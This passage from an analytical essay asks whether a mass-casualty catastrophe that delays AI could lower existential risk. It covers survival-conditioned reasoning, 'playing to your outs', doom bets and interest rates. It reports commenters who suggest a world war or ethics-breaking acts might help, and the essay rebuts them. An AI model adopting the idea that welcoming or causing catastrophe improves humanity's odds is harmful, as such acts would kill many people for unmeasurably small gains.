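MacAskill accepted the point but replied that it also weakens the case for working on alignment today. If alignment is certain to succeed or certain to fail, that work makes no difference. Someone objected that if success is certain, people should work on the other catastrophes that could still ruin the future.

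If a catastrophe happens before AI, there is no earlier success to learn from, so AI risk starts at 20% in all three rows. The rows differ in what a delay could achieve. If the 20% reflects only ignorance, which is the assumption that removes rerun risk entirely, neither five more years of research nor the loss of researchers can change the outcome, so delay has no benefit. The running example, where safety work lowers AI risk by 0.4 points a year, requires a difficulty somewhere in between.

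A first success would also be weaker evidence about a second attempt under different conditions. Alignment might be equally difficult technically for every civilisation, but the number of rival developers and the caution of their governments would differ. Other dangers seem to depend more on chance. MacAskill thinks engineered pandemics do, and nuclear war probably does too. In his essay, Tomasik mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who helped to avert an accidental nuclear war in 1983. If the outcome depended on one officer's judgement, humanity's survival of one Cold War is weak evidence that it would survive another.

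### What the next society would know

A second attempt would be safer if people remembered how the first one succeeded. MacAskill doubts they would remember without deliberate preparation. Most alignment research exists only in digital form. Solid-state drives can start to lose data after a few years without power, and hard drives last longer but eventually fail mechanically. A small number of researchers hold much of the practical knowledge, and most of them would die in a collapse that killed 90–99% of people.

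He suggests storing the main findings on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal in several places. The GitHub Arctic Code Vault already keeps computer code on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Some commenters were less worried. One thought the most important technical ideas would fit in a small book. Another expected the next society to work hard to recover old records, because anyone who knew in advance which technologies would succeed could become rich.

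That effort would recover knowledge of how to build AI as well as how to make it safe. One commenter therefore argued that the important thing is which kind of knowledge survives better. Losing both might be less dangerous than losing alignment research while keeping the methods for building powerful AI. But the same commenter wondered whether keeping those methods might help, because researchers could start useful alignment work earlier. This would be most likely if a shortage of computing power kept them from building dangerous systems straight away.

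The next society might be able to rediscover alignment methods without inheriting them. Some current methods are closely related to the methods that make AI capable, so a society that could build advanced AI would probably find them again. One example is reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding the behaviour people want. It is less clear that these methods will be enough for superintelligence. If safety turns out to depend on ideas separate from those that make AI capable, the next society would be less likely to rediscover them, and the archives would matter more.

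If civilization collapsed before building superintelligence, only unfinished alignment research would be left to preserve. Even a complete archive of that research would give the next society a head start but no tested solution.

### What the next society would value

MacAskill thinks today's world is unusually liberal and democratic, so a society that redeveloped from a much earlier stage would probably be less so. He admits that people have obvious reasons to be biased towards this view and that the case for it isn't very strong.

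He also believes present-day society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard. To illustrate, he supposes that AI risk is 5% now but would be 20% in a second attempt. With a 10% chance of a setback, rerun risk is then about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original AI risk. With the same figures, a collapse before AI would also be very harmful, because it would replace a 5% risk with a 20% one. Someone who thinks present-day society is handling AI unusually badly should expect a later society to do better.

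Tomasik calls a severe setback a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. He reasons that if lasting innovation needs institutions in which many people share power, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue, any society advanced enough to build AI would probably have such institutions. But he notes that China is technologically advanced without being a democracy, and he thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy because military conflict forces societies to develop it. Rodriguez expects more continuity, since many present-day institutions and norms are centuries old and could outlast a collapse.

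Collapse may also be more likely in some kinds of society than in others. One of MacAskill's commenters argued that a world government could prevent many of the wars that cause setbacks, so collapses would more often destroy a world of many independent, liberal states, and preventing collapses would tend to preserve liberal societies. But another commenter noted that if a dictatorship had already used AI to take permanent control, a collapse could give people a chance to escape it.

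## Planning only for the futures in which humanity survives

The calculations so far include every future, even those in which humanity dies out. Some people who think extinction is likely plan only for the futures in which humanity survives, because they reason that nothing they do now will matter once it is extinct. This survival-conditioned reasoning can make a catastrophe that delays AI look more important. If the delay makes survival more likely, the catastrophe is more common among futures in which humanity survives than among all futures.

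### Survival multiplied by value

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, sets out the mathematics behind this idea. It splits the expected value of an action into a part before 2100 and a part after. The later part is

P(survival) × value given survival + P(no survival) × value given no survival.

After an existential catastrophe the future is worth about zero, so the second term drops out, leaving *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. *F* is the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where 1 is the best future people could feasibly achieve.

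In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses this product to argue that more people should work on raising *F*. He thinks *S* is above 80% and *F* is below 10%. If *S* were 80% and *F* were 10%, removing all existential risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best future. Raising *F* to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. He admits that *F* may be much harder to change.

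The product does justify a limited form of survival-conditioned reasoning, but only when the plans being compared leave *S* the same. The better plan is then the one that gives the higher *F*, and planners can ignore futures without survivors.

Someone who works on preventing extinction has even less reason to assume survival. Suppose humanity is doomed in 80% of futures and safe in 10%, whatever anyone does, and in the last 10% survives only if safety research succeeds. The research matters only in that last 10%, which includes futures where it fails and everyone dies. Planning only for futures in which humanity survives would leave out those failures and include the safe futures, where the research makes no difference.

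### Why a delaying catastrophe gains weight

The survival posterior is the probability distribution over futures once one assumes that humanity survives. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an event in that distribution:

P(event | survival) = P(event) × P(survival | event) / P(survival).

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that delays AI. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving without the catastrophe and an 82% chance with it, the overall chance of survival is 80.04%. The probability of the catastrophe given survival is 0.0164/0.8004, which is still about 2%. If the chances of survival are instead 5% without the catastrophe and 10% with it, the probability of the catastrophe given survival is 0.002/0.051, or about 3.9%.

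Such shifts can be larger for pessimists. Assuming survival multiplies the odds of the catastrophe by the chance of survival with it divided by the chance of survival without it. Since no chance can exceed 100%, this ratio can be at most 1.25 if survival without the catastrophe is 80% likely, but it can be as high as 20 if survival is 5% likely. The ratio is below 1 when the catastrophe makes survival less likely. In the running example, a five-year delay with an *m* of 1.25 lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 77.1%, so assuming survival makes the pandemic slightly less likely.

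On learning that humanity had survived, someone should raise their estimate of the catastrophe's probability from 2% to 3.9%. This revision doesn't make the catastrophe desirable. Nor is it evidence that the catastrophe helps, because the calculation assumed that the catastrophe doubles the chance of survival from 5% to 10%. Anyone who counts both the doubling and the higher posterior in the catastrophe's favour is counting the same thing twice. Even in the pessimistic case, about 96% of surviving futures contain no such catastrophe.

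A play-money market on the forecasting site Manifold gives rough odds for each route to survival, given that humanity survives. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* lists Yudkowsky's possible reasons. In March 2026, traders gave about 2% to the option in which civilisation collapses before powerful AI is built and a wiser civilisation replaces it. The three leading options, which totalled 45%, all involved alignment being easier than Yudkowsky expects.

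So these traders don't think a collapse is a likely explanation for a good outcome. But the market doesn't show how likely they think a collapse is overall, so it's unclear whether assuming a good outcome raised their estimate. The market also requires more than survival, since an "okay" outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value of an ideal one. Yudkowsky warns on the market's page that splitting good outcomes into many separate stories makes them seem more probable than they are.

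### What the survivors would lose

Someone who counts only the futures in which humanity survives still has to count everything that happens in them. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity but delayed AI, and humanity survived, those people would still be dead, and the survivors would be poorer and have weaker institutions. A catastrophe can therefore raise *S* and lower *F*.

Write *S*₀ and *F*₀ for the values without the event and *S*₁ and *F*₁ for the values with it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the change in expected value into two parts:

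(*S*₁ − *S*₀)*F*₀ + *S*₁(*F*₁ − *F*₀).

The first is the effect of changing the chance of survival, and the second is the effect of changing what survival is worth. The total is positive only if

*F*₁/*F*₀ > *S*₀/*S*₁.

The table applies this to the two cases above, supposing that the event makes surviving futures 10% worse. Values are in units of *F*₀.

| | Survival rises from 80% to 82% | Survival rises from 5% to 10% |
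|---|---|---|
| Effect of extra survival | +0.020 | +0.050 |
| Effect of worse futures | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Total | −0.062 | +0.040 |
| Fall in *F* that cancels the gain | 2.4% | 50% |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, the event's harm to the futures in which humanity would have survived anyway is four times its benefit. If the chance is 5%, there are so few of these futures that the event's benefit exceeds its harm.

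The positive result depends on the event doubling the chance of survival, which a short delay would be unlikely to do. If a pandemic delayed AI by two years and safety work removed 0.4 points of AI risk a year, as in the running example, survival would rise from 5% to only about 5.8%. Worse conditions that made AI even 1% more dangerous would cancel that gain, because when AI risk is close to 95%, a small proportional increase in it removes a large share of the remaining chance of survival.

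The formula also covers only the period after 2100. The people a pandemic killed would lose the rest of their lives whether or not humanity later died out, so their deaths count in every future. Multiplying the whole loss by a 5% or 10% chance of survival would leave out most of it.

If only people now alive count, killing a tenth of them lowers *F* by roughly 10%. If later generations count too, the fall depends mainly on whether the damage lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to think it could. Advanced AI may soon make some arrangements effectively permanent, such as who holds power, what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. If a pandemic left authoritarian governments in charge when these arrangements became permanent, *F* could be lower for as long as civilisation lasted.

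Forethought gives an example with the same structure. In it, terrorists have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to zero. But the government would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. Expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, even though survival would become more likely.

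Someone who considered only survival would choose the world government. Bostrom proposed such a rule, called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule works if nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because *F* then hardly varies. Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might approach the best one over time. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator could find out what is good and not care. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that Bostrom himself called the rule "at best" a rule of thumb.

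### Which futures a catastrophe would rescue

Even the first part of the sum, the effect of extra survival, may be smaller than it looks. Trammell argued in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) that people trying to prevent extinction should ask what kind of world they would be saving, because a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other ways.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* illustrates this with two equally likely states of the world.

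| State | Risk of existential catastrophe | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world was badly run is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The expected value of the rescued future is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of the 10% average.

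In the same example, a pandemic might raise the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. If the rescued futures are a typical sample of the lost ones, they too are worth 1.9% on average. The futures in which humanity would have survived anyway are worth about 12% on average, because most of them are well run. The rescued futures therefore raise total expected value by only 0.4%, and the gain would be cancelled if the pandemic also made every surviving future 0.4% worse. If the rescued futures were worth as much as the others, cancelling the gain would take a fall of 2.4%.

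Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction, which is that much better algorithms may be possible than anyone has found. If so, AI would be more dangerous because it could improve very suddenly, but a surviving civilisation could also do more with its computers, which would make rescued futures unusually valuable. Forethought finds this argument less convincing. It also seems less relevant to a pandemic, which would help most where developers were being reckless.

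### "Playing to your outs"

Survival-conditioned reasoning is also a way of staying motivated. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds (the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction) adds one unit, however low the odds are. Raising the chance of survival from 5% to 10% adds about 1.1 units, and raising it from 80% to 82% adds about 0.2. The first gain is nearly six times the second in dignity but only 2.5 times in percentage points, so maximising dignity is not quite the same as maximising the chance of survival.

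In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted the aim but found the phrase depressing. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a draw that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which draws could still win, and play as though one of them will come. Ladish thought people working on AI risk should do the same, but he didn't know of any outs, so he expected them to spend most of their time looking for some.

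Yudkowsky had already warned against one version of this, in which someone argues that if their plan can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume it will. He answered that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption, because they go on to assume away each new unwelcome fact for the same reason. Three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true have only a one in a thousand chance of all being true, so a person who makes them is almost certainly planning for a world they don't live in.

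He also thought this was a mistake about what surviving futures look like. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpected went right and people who had stayed realistic were ready to use it. The specific miracle people hope for is much less likely than some miracle or other, and those who have bet everything on it may be unable to use a different one.

A plan's effects when its assumption is false matter as much as its effects when it is true. Suppose the chance of survival is 5% and a plan depends on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the plan raises the chance of survival to 15%. If it is false, the plan wastes money and trust, and the chance of survival falls to 3%. The average is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 3%, or 4.2%, so the plan makes extinction more likely, even though it looks excellent to someone who assumes it will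 work.

Ladish agreed that nobody should assume a particular unlikely scheme will succeed. He distinguished unlikely events that a plan assumes for convenience from things that must go right in any successful plan. If survival requires several unlikely things to happen together, it can make sense to work on one of them without expecting the others to happen. This seems right for alignment research, which would be useful in many futures. The same reasoning does not justify causing or welcoming a disaster, which would do harm in nearly all of those futures.

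### Whether the idea encourages reckless acts

Ladish anticipated being asked whether his slogan would encourage crazy or violent acts. He answered that most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". Several readers thought this answer was too brief.

One reader pointed out that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who sees only one hope may destroy other chances of survival without noticing, and a drastic act can look rational to someone who has silently assumed that no one else will find a better approach. The same reader noted that causing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a slogan could do harm overall even if it misled very few people. Ladish called the concern legitimate. He thought people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the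 Japanese cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, though that attack did kill people.

Another reader objected to treating survival as winning a game. In most games, the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player should sacrifice anything for a chance of winning. In life, great hardship might be worth accepting for a 2-point improvement in the chance of survival, but not for a 0.02-point one. This is another form of the inequality between *S* and *F*, because calling something an out doesn't tell us how much we would have to sacrifice for it.

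Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post extended the argument to mass-casualty catastrophes. One could imagine a third world war turning out to be a great thing because it would destroy data centres and chip factories. Someone replied that the war would cause only a brief delay on a timeline that might run for billions of years. Another commenter thought people should break ethical rules if doing so improved the odds of survival by even one in 100,000. Others answered that most people can't judge such tiny effects and are often wrong even about whether an action would help or hurt.

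That reply is hard to rebut. The effect of a pandemic on existential risk is uncertain by whole percentage points in either direction, so nobody could detect a benefit of 0.001 points. A drastic act to gain a few more years would also do certain harm, and Yudkowsky added that, on the pessimists' own view, extinction would almost certainly follow anyway.

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues suggested that talk of dignity could help people accept bad odds without deceiving themselves or abandoning their ethics, and that talk of outs could help them work from day to day.

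### Why surviving futures are hard to plan for

MacAskill's case for improving *F* doesn't strictly require survival to be likely. Even if the chance of extinction were 99%, raising *F* a hundredfold would do as much good as removing all the risk. A later LessWrong essay argues, for three reasons, that this isn't a practical aim when survival is unlikely.

The first is that the surviving futures would be strange. If survival is likely, most of them resemble what people already expect, and existing trends are a fair guide. If it is unlikely, something unusual has probably happened in them: a coup that used AI, attacks that halted AI development, or a collapse that destroyed most human knowledge. But if survival depended only on the random numbers used to start one AI system's training, a surviving future could be otherwise ordinary. The essay's author expects such cases to be a minority.

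Assuming survival can also change moral beliefs. The essay gives the example of someone who is unsure whether animals matter as much as humans and whether people can build machines as intelligent as themselves. Both answers depend partly on whether humans are special in some deep way. If they are, animals are less likely to matter equally, and human-level machines are less likely to be possible, which makes survival more likely. Assuming survival therefore lowers this person's credence that animals matter equally from 59% to 34%.

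These illustrative numbers produce the same shift.

| | Humans are special | Humans are not special |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that animals matter equally | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 45% | 10% |

The initial credence about animals is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80%, or 59%. The probability that humans are special and humanity survives is 13.5%, and the probability that they are not special and humanity survives is 7%. Given survival, the probability that humans are special is therefore about 66%, and the credence about animals falls to 0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 80%, or 34%.

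The arithmetic is correct, but the person has learned nothing about animals. The 34% figure is right for a choice that matters only if humanity survives, such as how to treat animals in space settlements. For a choice about farm animals today, the right figure is still 59%, because the person has assumed that humanity survives without gaining any evidence that it will.

Surviving futures would also differ more, so a plan that helps in one could do harm in another. Suppose governments of ordinary competence would let AI destroy humanity. People might survive because governments were unexpectedly wise and acted on early warnings, or because they were unexpectedly foolish and started a nuclear war that stopped AI. Giving governments more power over AI companies would probably improve the first future and worsen the second. A planner who knows only that humanity survived can't tell which future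 to prepare for.

Finally, whatever saved humanity may also have undone earlier plans. If present policies lead to extinction, then survival probably means that something replaced those policies, including any improvements people had made to them. A law passed today on the rights of digital beings might not outlast a war, a coup or a collapse. The problem is worst for anyone who expects a mass-casualty catastrophe to save humanity, because such a catastrophe would be especially likely to destroy the institutions they would want to guide the recovery.

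## Bets that pay only if the bettor survives

A catastrophe can improve humanity's chance of survival and still worsen an individual's, because the individual might be among the dead. Suppose an event kills a random share *f* of people and lowers the later risk of extinction from *r*₀ to *r*₁. A random person is more likely to live through both dangers only if

(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*₁) > 1 − *r*₀, which simplifies to *f* < (*r*₀ − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₁).

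In the running example, a five-year delay lowers total risk from 20% to 18.4%. If every existential catastrophe kills everyone, the limit on *f* is 0.016/0.816, or about 2%. The imagined pandemic kills 10%, so it lowers a person's chance of surviving from 80% to about 73%. People in rich countries might be less likely to die, but a pandemic that followed the pattern of 1918 would still kill about 2.4% of Americans, which is above the limit.

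The 2% limit also leaves out people who die of ordinary causes during the delay, and those deaths alone cancel the gain for a random person.

### The pessimist's case

Someone who thinks extinction is very likely gets a different answer. A catastrophe that kills a fraction *f* of humanity improves a random person's chance of survival only if it multiplies the chance of avoiding extinction by more than 1/(1 − *f*), which is easier when that chance is small. If a pandemic caused a delay that lowered the risk of extinction from 95% to 90%, the chance of avoiding extinction would double, so a random person's chance of survival would improve as long as the pandemic killed less than half of humanity. If it killed a tenth, that person's chance of living through both dangers would rise from 5% to 9%.

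The table shows how much this depends on the assumed fall in risk. The pessimist's rows ignore background risk, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Risk without the event | Risk with it | Limit on *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, two-year delay | 20% | 19.4% | under 1% |
| Running example, five-year delay | 20% | 18.4% | 2% |
| Pessimist, risk falls 1 point a year for five years | 95% | 90% | 50% |
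| The same, but AI becomes 5% more dangerous | 95% | 94.5% | 9% |
| Pessimist, risk falls 0.1 points a year for five years | 95% | 94.5% | 9% |

People who put the risk at 95% usually think that alignment needs decades of work, or that developers will ignore safety researchers' findings. In either case, five more years would change little, so the last row fits their view better than the third. A pessimist could consistently think that the main need is more time. But people who campaign for a pause in AI development want governments to enforce it and researchers to use it, and a pandemic wouldn't guarantee either.

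Anyone who considers only the futures in which they survive drops *f* from the calculation, so a pandemic that kills half of humanity seems to do them no harm. Few people reason this way on purpose, except perhaps believers in quantum immortality, whom Turchin and Miller (2025) discuss. But bets can have the same effect, because bettors can collect only if they survive.

### How a bet on doom works

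If Alice thinks the world will end next year and Bob doesn't, Alice can't gain from an ordinary bet, because nobody will pay her if she is right. *Betting on bad futures* recounts a solution that Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 2012. Bob pays Alice now, so she can spend the money before the end she predicts, and she pays him back a larger sum if the world is still there.

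The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Under the terms he published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI with the wrong goals has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, although in the second case he probably couldn't collect. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir takes on the debt if the heir inherited more than $200 of value.

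Grilo (2024) describes a larger bet, made that year, in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all*. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In return, Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is still alive at the end of 2027. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn also accepted $250 from him in 2026, on the same terms as Yudkowsky.

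To find the break-even probability, suppose the pessimist receives 1 unit now and must repay *k* units if the world survives. Let *G* be what 1 unit would grow to by the deadline in an ordinary investment, after inflation. The repayment is then worth *k*/*G* today. If *p* is the probability that the world ends before the deadline, the pessimist gains when

1 > (1 − *p*)*k*/*G*, which means *p* > 1 − *G*/*k*.

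Grilo assumed a return of 5% a year, the average for global stocks since 1900. Over the 3.67 years of his bet, *G* is 1.20, so the break-even probability is 40%. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile for him if he expected to receive at least 60% of the money, and he expected 90%. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would not have to repay because of doom, so both men expected to gain.

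| Bet | Paid now | Owed later | Years | Equivalent real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | under 4 | over 19% | about 40% |

The last column assumes Grilo's 5% return for all three bets. A 2% return would raise the longest bet's break-even probability from 6% to 35%. The terms therefore reflect interest rates as much as AI risk, and Caplan regarded his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

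### Why the odds reveal so little

One commenter told Colbourn that he would do better to borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 four years later. Neither a bank nor Grilo can collect after the end of the world, so the chance of doom reduces the expected cost of a loan and of a bet in the same proportion. A pessimist who can get either should take the cheaper one, however likely doom is.

Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. Loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, and the rate could rise. He bet mainly to show that he meant what he said about AI, but he also thought the money would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much would in 2028. Another reader objected that people who bet for publicity make bets weaker evidence of what people believe. That seems right, though Colbourn's own probabilities made the bet favourable.

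Bets on doom are also hard to secure. The optimist wants a guarantee of repayment, because otherwise he has to trust someone who expects never to have to pay. But a pessimist who sets aside €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the end. Yudkowsky made this point to Colbourn in the comments. Colbourn answered that he meant to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years.

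Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than he suggests. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 60% still sees a 40% chance of surviving with the debt, and may care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying the time before it.

### When a catastrophe moves the deadline

All three bets have a fixed deadline, so they test only whether AI destroys humanity by then. Suppose AI would have killed everyone in late 2027, but a pandemic earlier that year delays this until late 2029. If Colbourn or any of his heirs survives the pandemic, Grilo wins the €20,000. Colbourn's forecast would look wrong, although he was right about what AI would have done without the pandemic.

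Before betting, a pessimist should account for the chance that a catastrophe delays AI past the deadline. If the chance of doom by the deadline is 60% without a catastrophe, and there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, the pessimist should compare 0.9 × 60%, or 54%, with the break-even probability. The delay might save the pessimist's life, but the debt would then fall due, perhaps just after the catastrophe had ruined their finances.

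### A bet on the catastrophe itself

Two people could instead bet on whether the catastrophe will happen, with the loser paying afterwards. If it happens, the winner collects only if both are alive and the loser can still pay. If each bettor independently has a probability *f* of dying in the catastrophe, the chance that both survive is (1 − *f*)². Even if a surviving loser always pays in full, the promised payment is worth 81% of its face value when *f* is 10%, 25% when *f* is 50% and 1% when *f* is 90%.

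If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, someone betting on it at fair odds should risk about 11 cents to win a dollar. But the dollar is paid only if both parties to the bet survive, which happens in a quarter of the cases where the catastrophe occurs, so the bettor should risk less than 3 cents. Anyone who read those odds as a probability would put the chance of the catastrophe at 2.7% instead of 10%.

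The two bettors' deaths are unlikely to be independent. If each has a 50% chance of surviving, but they live in the same town and either both live or both die, the payment is worth half its face value instead of a quarter. If an exchange held the stakes in advance, the loser would not need to survive, but the exchange would have to keep working.

The value of a bet depends just as much on what the payout can buy after the catastrophe. Economists often assume that one more unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η) to someone who already consumes *C*, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 2 and the catastrophe halves the survivors' consumption, an extra unit is worth four times as much to them. That would exactly cancel the discount for deaths if the bet paid in food or fuel, but a payment in a currency that had collapsed could be worthless. The market price of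 such a bet could therefore be far above or below the real probability.

### Why extinction forecasts don't reward pessimists

A market on human extinction is the clearest example of this problem. A share that pays $1 if everyone dies is worth nothing even to a buyer who expects extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A share that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every future where anyone can collect, so traders who care only about profit will push the price of extinction towards zero.

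Scoring forecasters instead of paying traders has the same problem. A common rule penalises a forecast *q* by (*q* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an ordinary event has a 30% chance minimises their expected penalty by answering 30%. If the event is extinction, forecasters can be penalised only if it doesn't happen, so answering 0% minimises the penalty. Forecasters may still answer honestly because they care about accuracy, but the scoring gives them no reason to.

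Some questions explicitly exclude extinction. Manifold Markets' *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* asks whether Yudkowsky will then admit he was wrong. If every human dies within two years of the economy becoming mostly automated, the question resolves to "N/A". Traders are forecasting what Yudkowsky would do if humanity survives, so a high price would not be evidence that survival is likely.

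People can also bet on changes they would live to see. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. People can survive either kind of change, so the loser can pay afterwards. Such a bet gives useful evidence about extinction only if dramatic economic change would come before it.

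### Interest rates as evidence

If a bet on doom is a kind of loan, interest rates on ordinary loans might reflect what people expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save because they will need the money less. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates to attract savings.

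In the simplest model,

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to consume at one time instead of another. The term ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but people came to expect a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would rise to about 7%.

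When Chow and colleagues wrote their forum post, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their evidence from many countries supports a link between expected growth and real rates, but low rates can have other causes. Uncertainty about future income makes people save more, which lowers rates. Growth might also leave rates unchanged if new products keep extra money as valuable as before, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. In those two cases, a fear of extinction would still raise rates.

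Later models differ even on whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that rates could rise substantially before AI arrives, even without any fear of extinction, if people expect it to transfer workers' incomes to whoever is wealthy at the time. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper with a model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero.

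Fear of a mass-casualty catastrophe can push interest rates in the opposite direction from fear of extinction. Suppose that savers care only about their own consumption, η is 2 and government bonds always pay while anyone is alive. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises the real rate by about one percentage point. A 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and halves the survivors' consumption has a different effect. A saver has only a half chance of being alive to use the bond, but the money would be worth four times as much to a survivor, so the bond is worth twice as much in that future as in an ordinary one. This risk lowers the rate by about one point, so if savers feared both dangers, the two effects would roughly cancel.

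*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around the dates of 30 major AI model releases by leading companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when a public forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13, when the forecast moved later.

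In their simplest model, this would mean that each release either lowered expected consumption growth or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, because a bond is worthless in both. Investors might have become less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it, and the yields alone don't show which.

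Andrews and Farboodi tested whether extreme outcomes could fully explain the changes in bond prices by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature at the same time. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability would move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so something else must have contributed. For example, AI might be shifting wealth towards people who save more, or making government debt seem safer, though the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no clear pattern. The results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't provide a market estimate of extinction risk.

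The same test shows a general limit of market evidence. Any comparison between two assets that pay at the same time depends only on the futures in which payment still matters to someone, so we can't use it to estimate how likely those futures are.

### Counting the people who die

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, consider a disaster's harm to society as a whole, counting the dead as well as the survivors. Most economic models of rare disasters include only lost wealth. Martin and Pindyck model two kinds of disaster that strike at random. One permanently reduces everyone's consumption, and the other kills a random share of people but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged.

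To put both on one scale, they use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying. Typical estimates are between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck mostly use 7. If *s* is that multiple, a death is as bad as a fall in one person's consumption to a fraction

ε = [1 + *s*(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))

of its former level. With *s* at 7 and η at 2, ε is 1/8, so a death is equivalent to losing about 88% of one's consumption. By the same method, killing a tenth of the population is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 41%. Because these losses are so large, they estimate that society should be willing to give up about 10% of its consumption permanently to remove the risk of pandemics like that of 1918, assuming a 2% chance of one each year. Around 40% of that amount is due to the separate danger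 of economic disasters, since people who might become poorer have more reason to avoid further losses.

The value of a statistical life is a weak basis for such large numbers because it comes from people's choices about small risks, such as taking a more dangerous job for higher pay. Multiplying it by the population of the United States gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. But even with *s* at 2 or 3, Martin and Pindyck find that avoiding pandemics is worth 4–9% of consumption.

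Their formula also helps to explain why a pessimist might accept expensive loans. For someone with wealth *w* and a probability *p* of dying,

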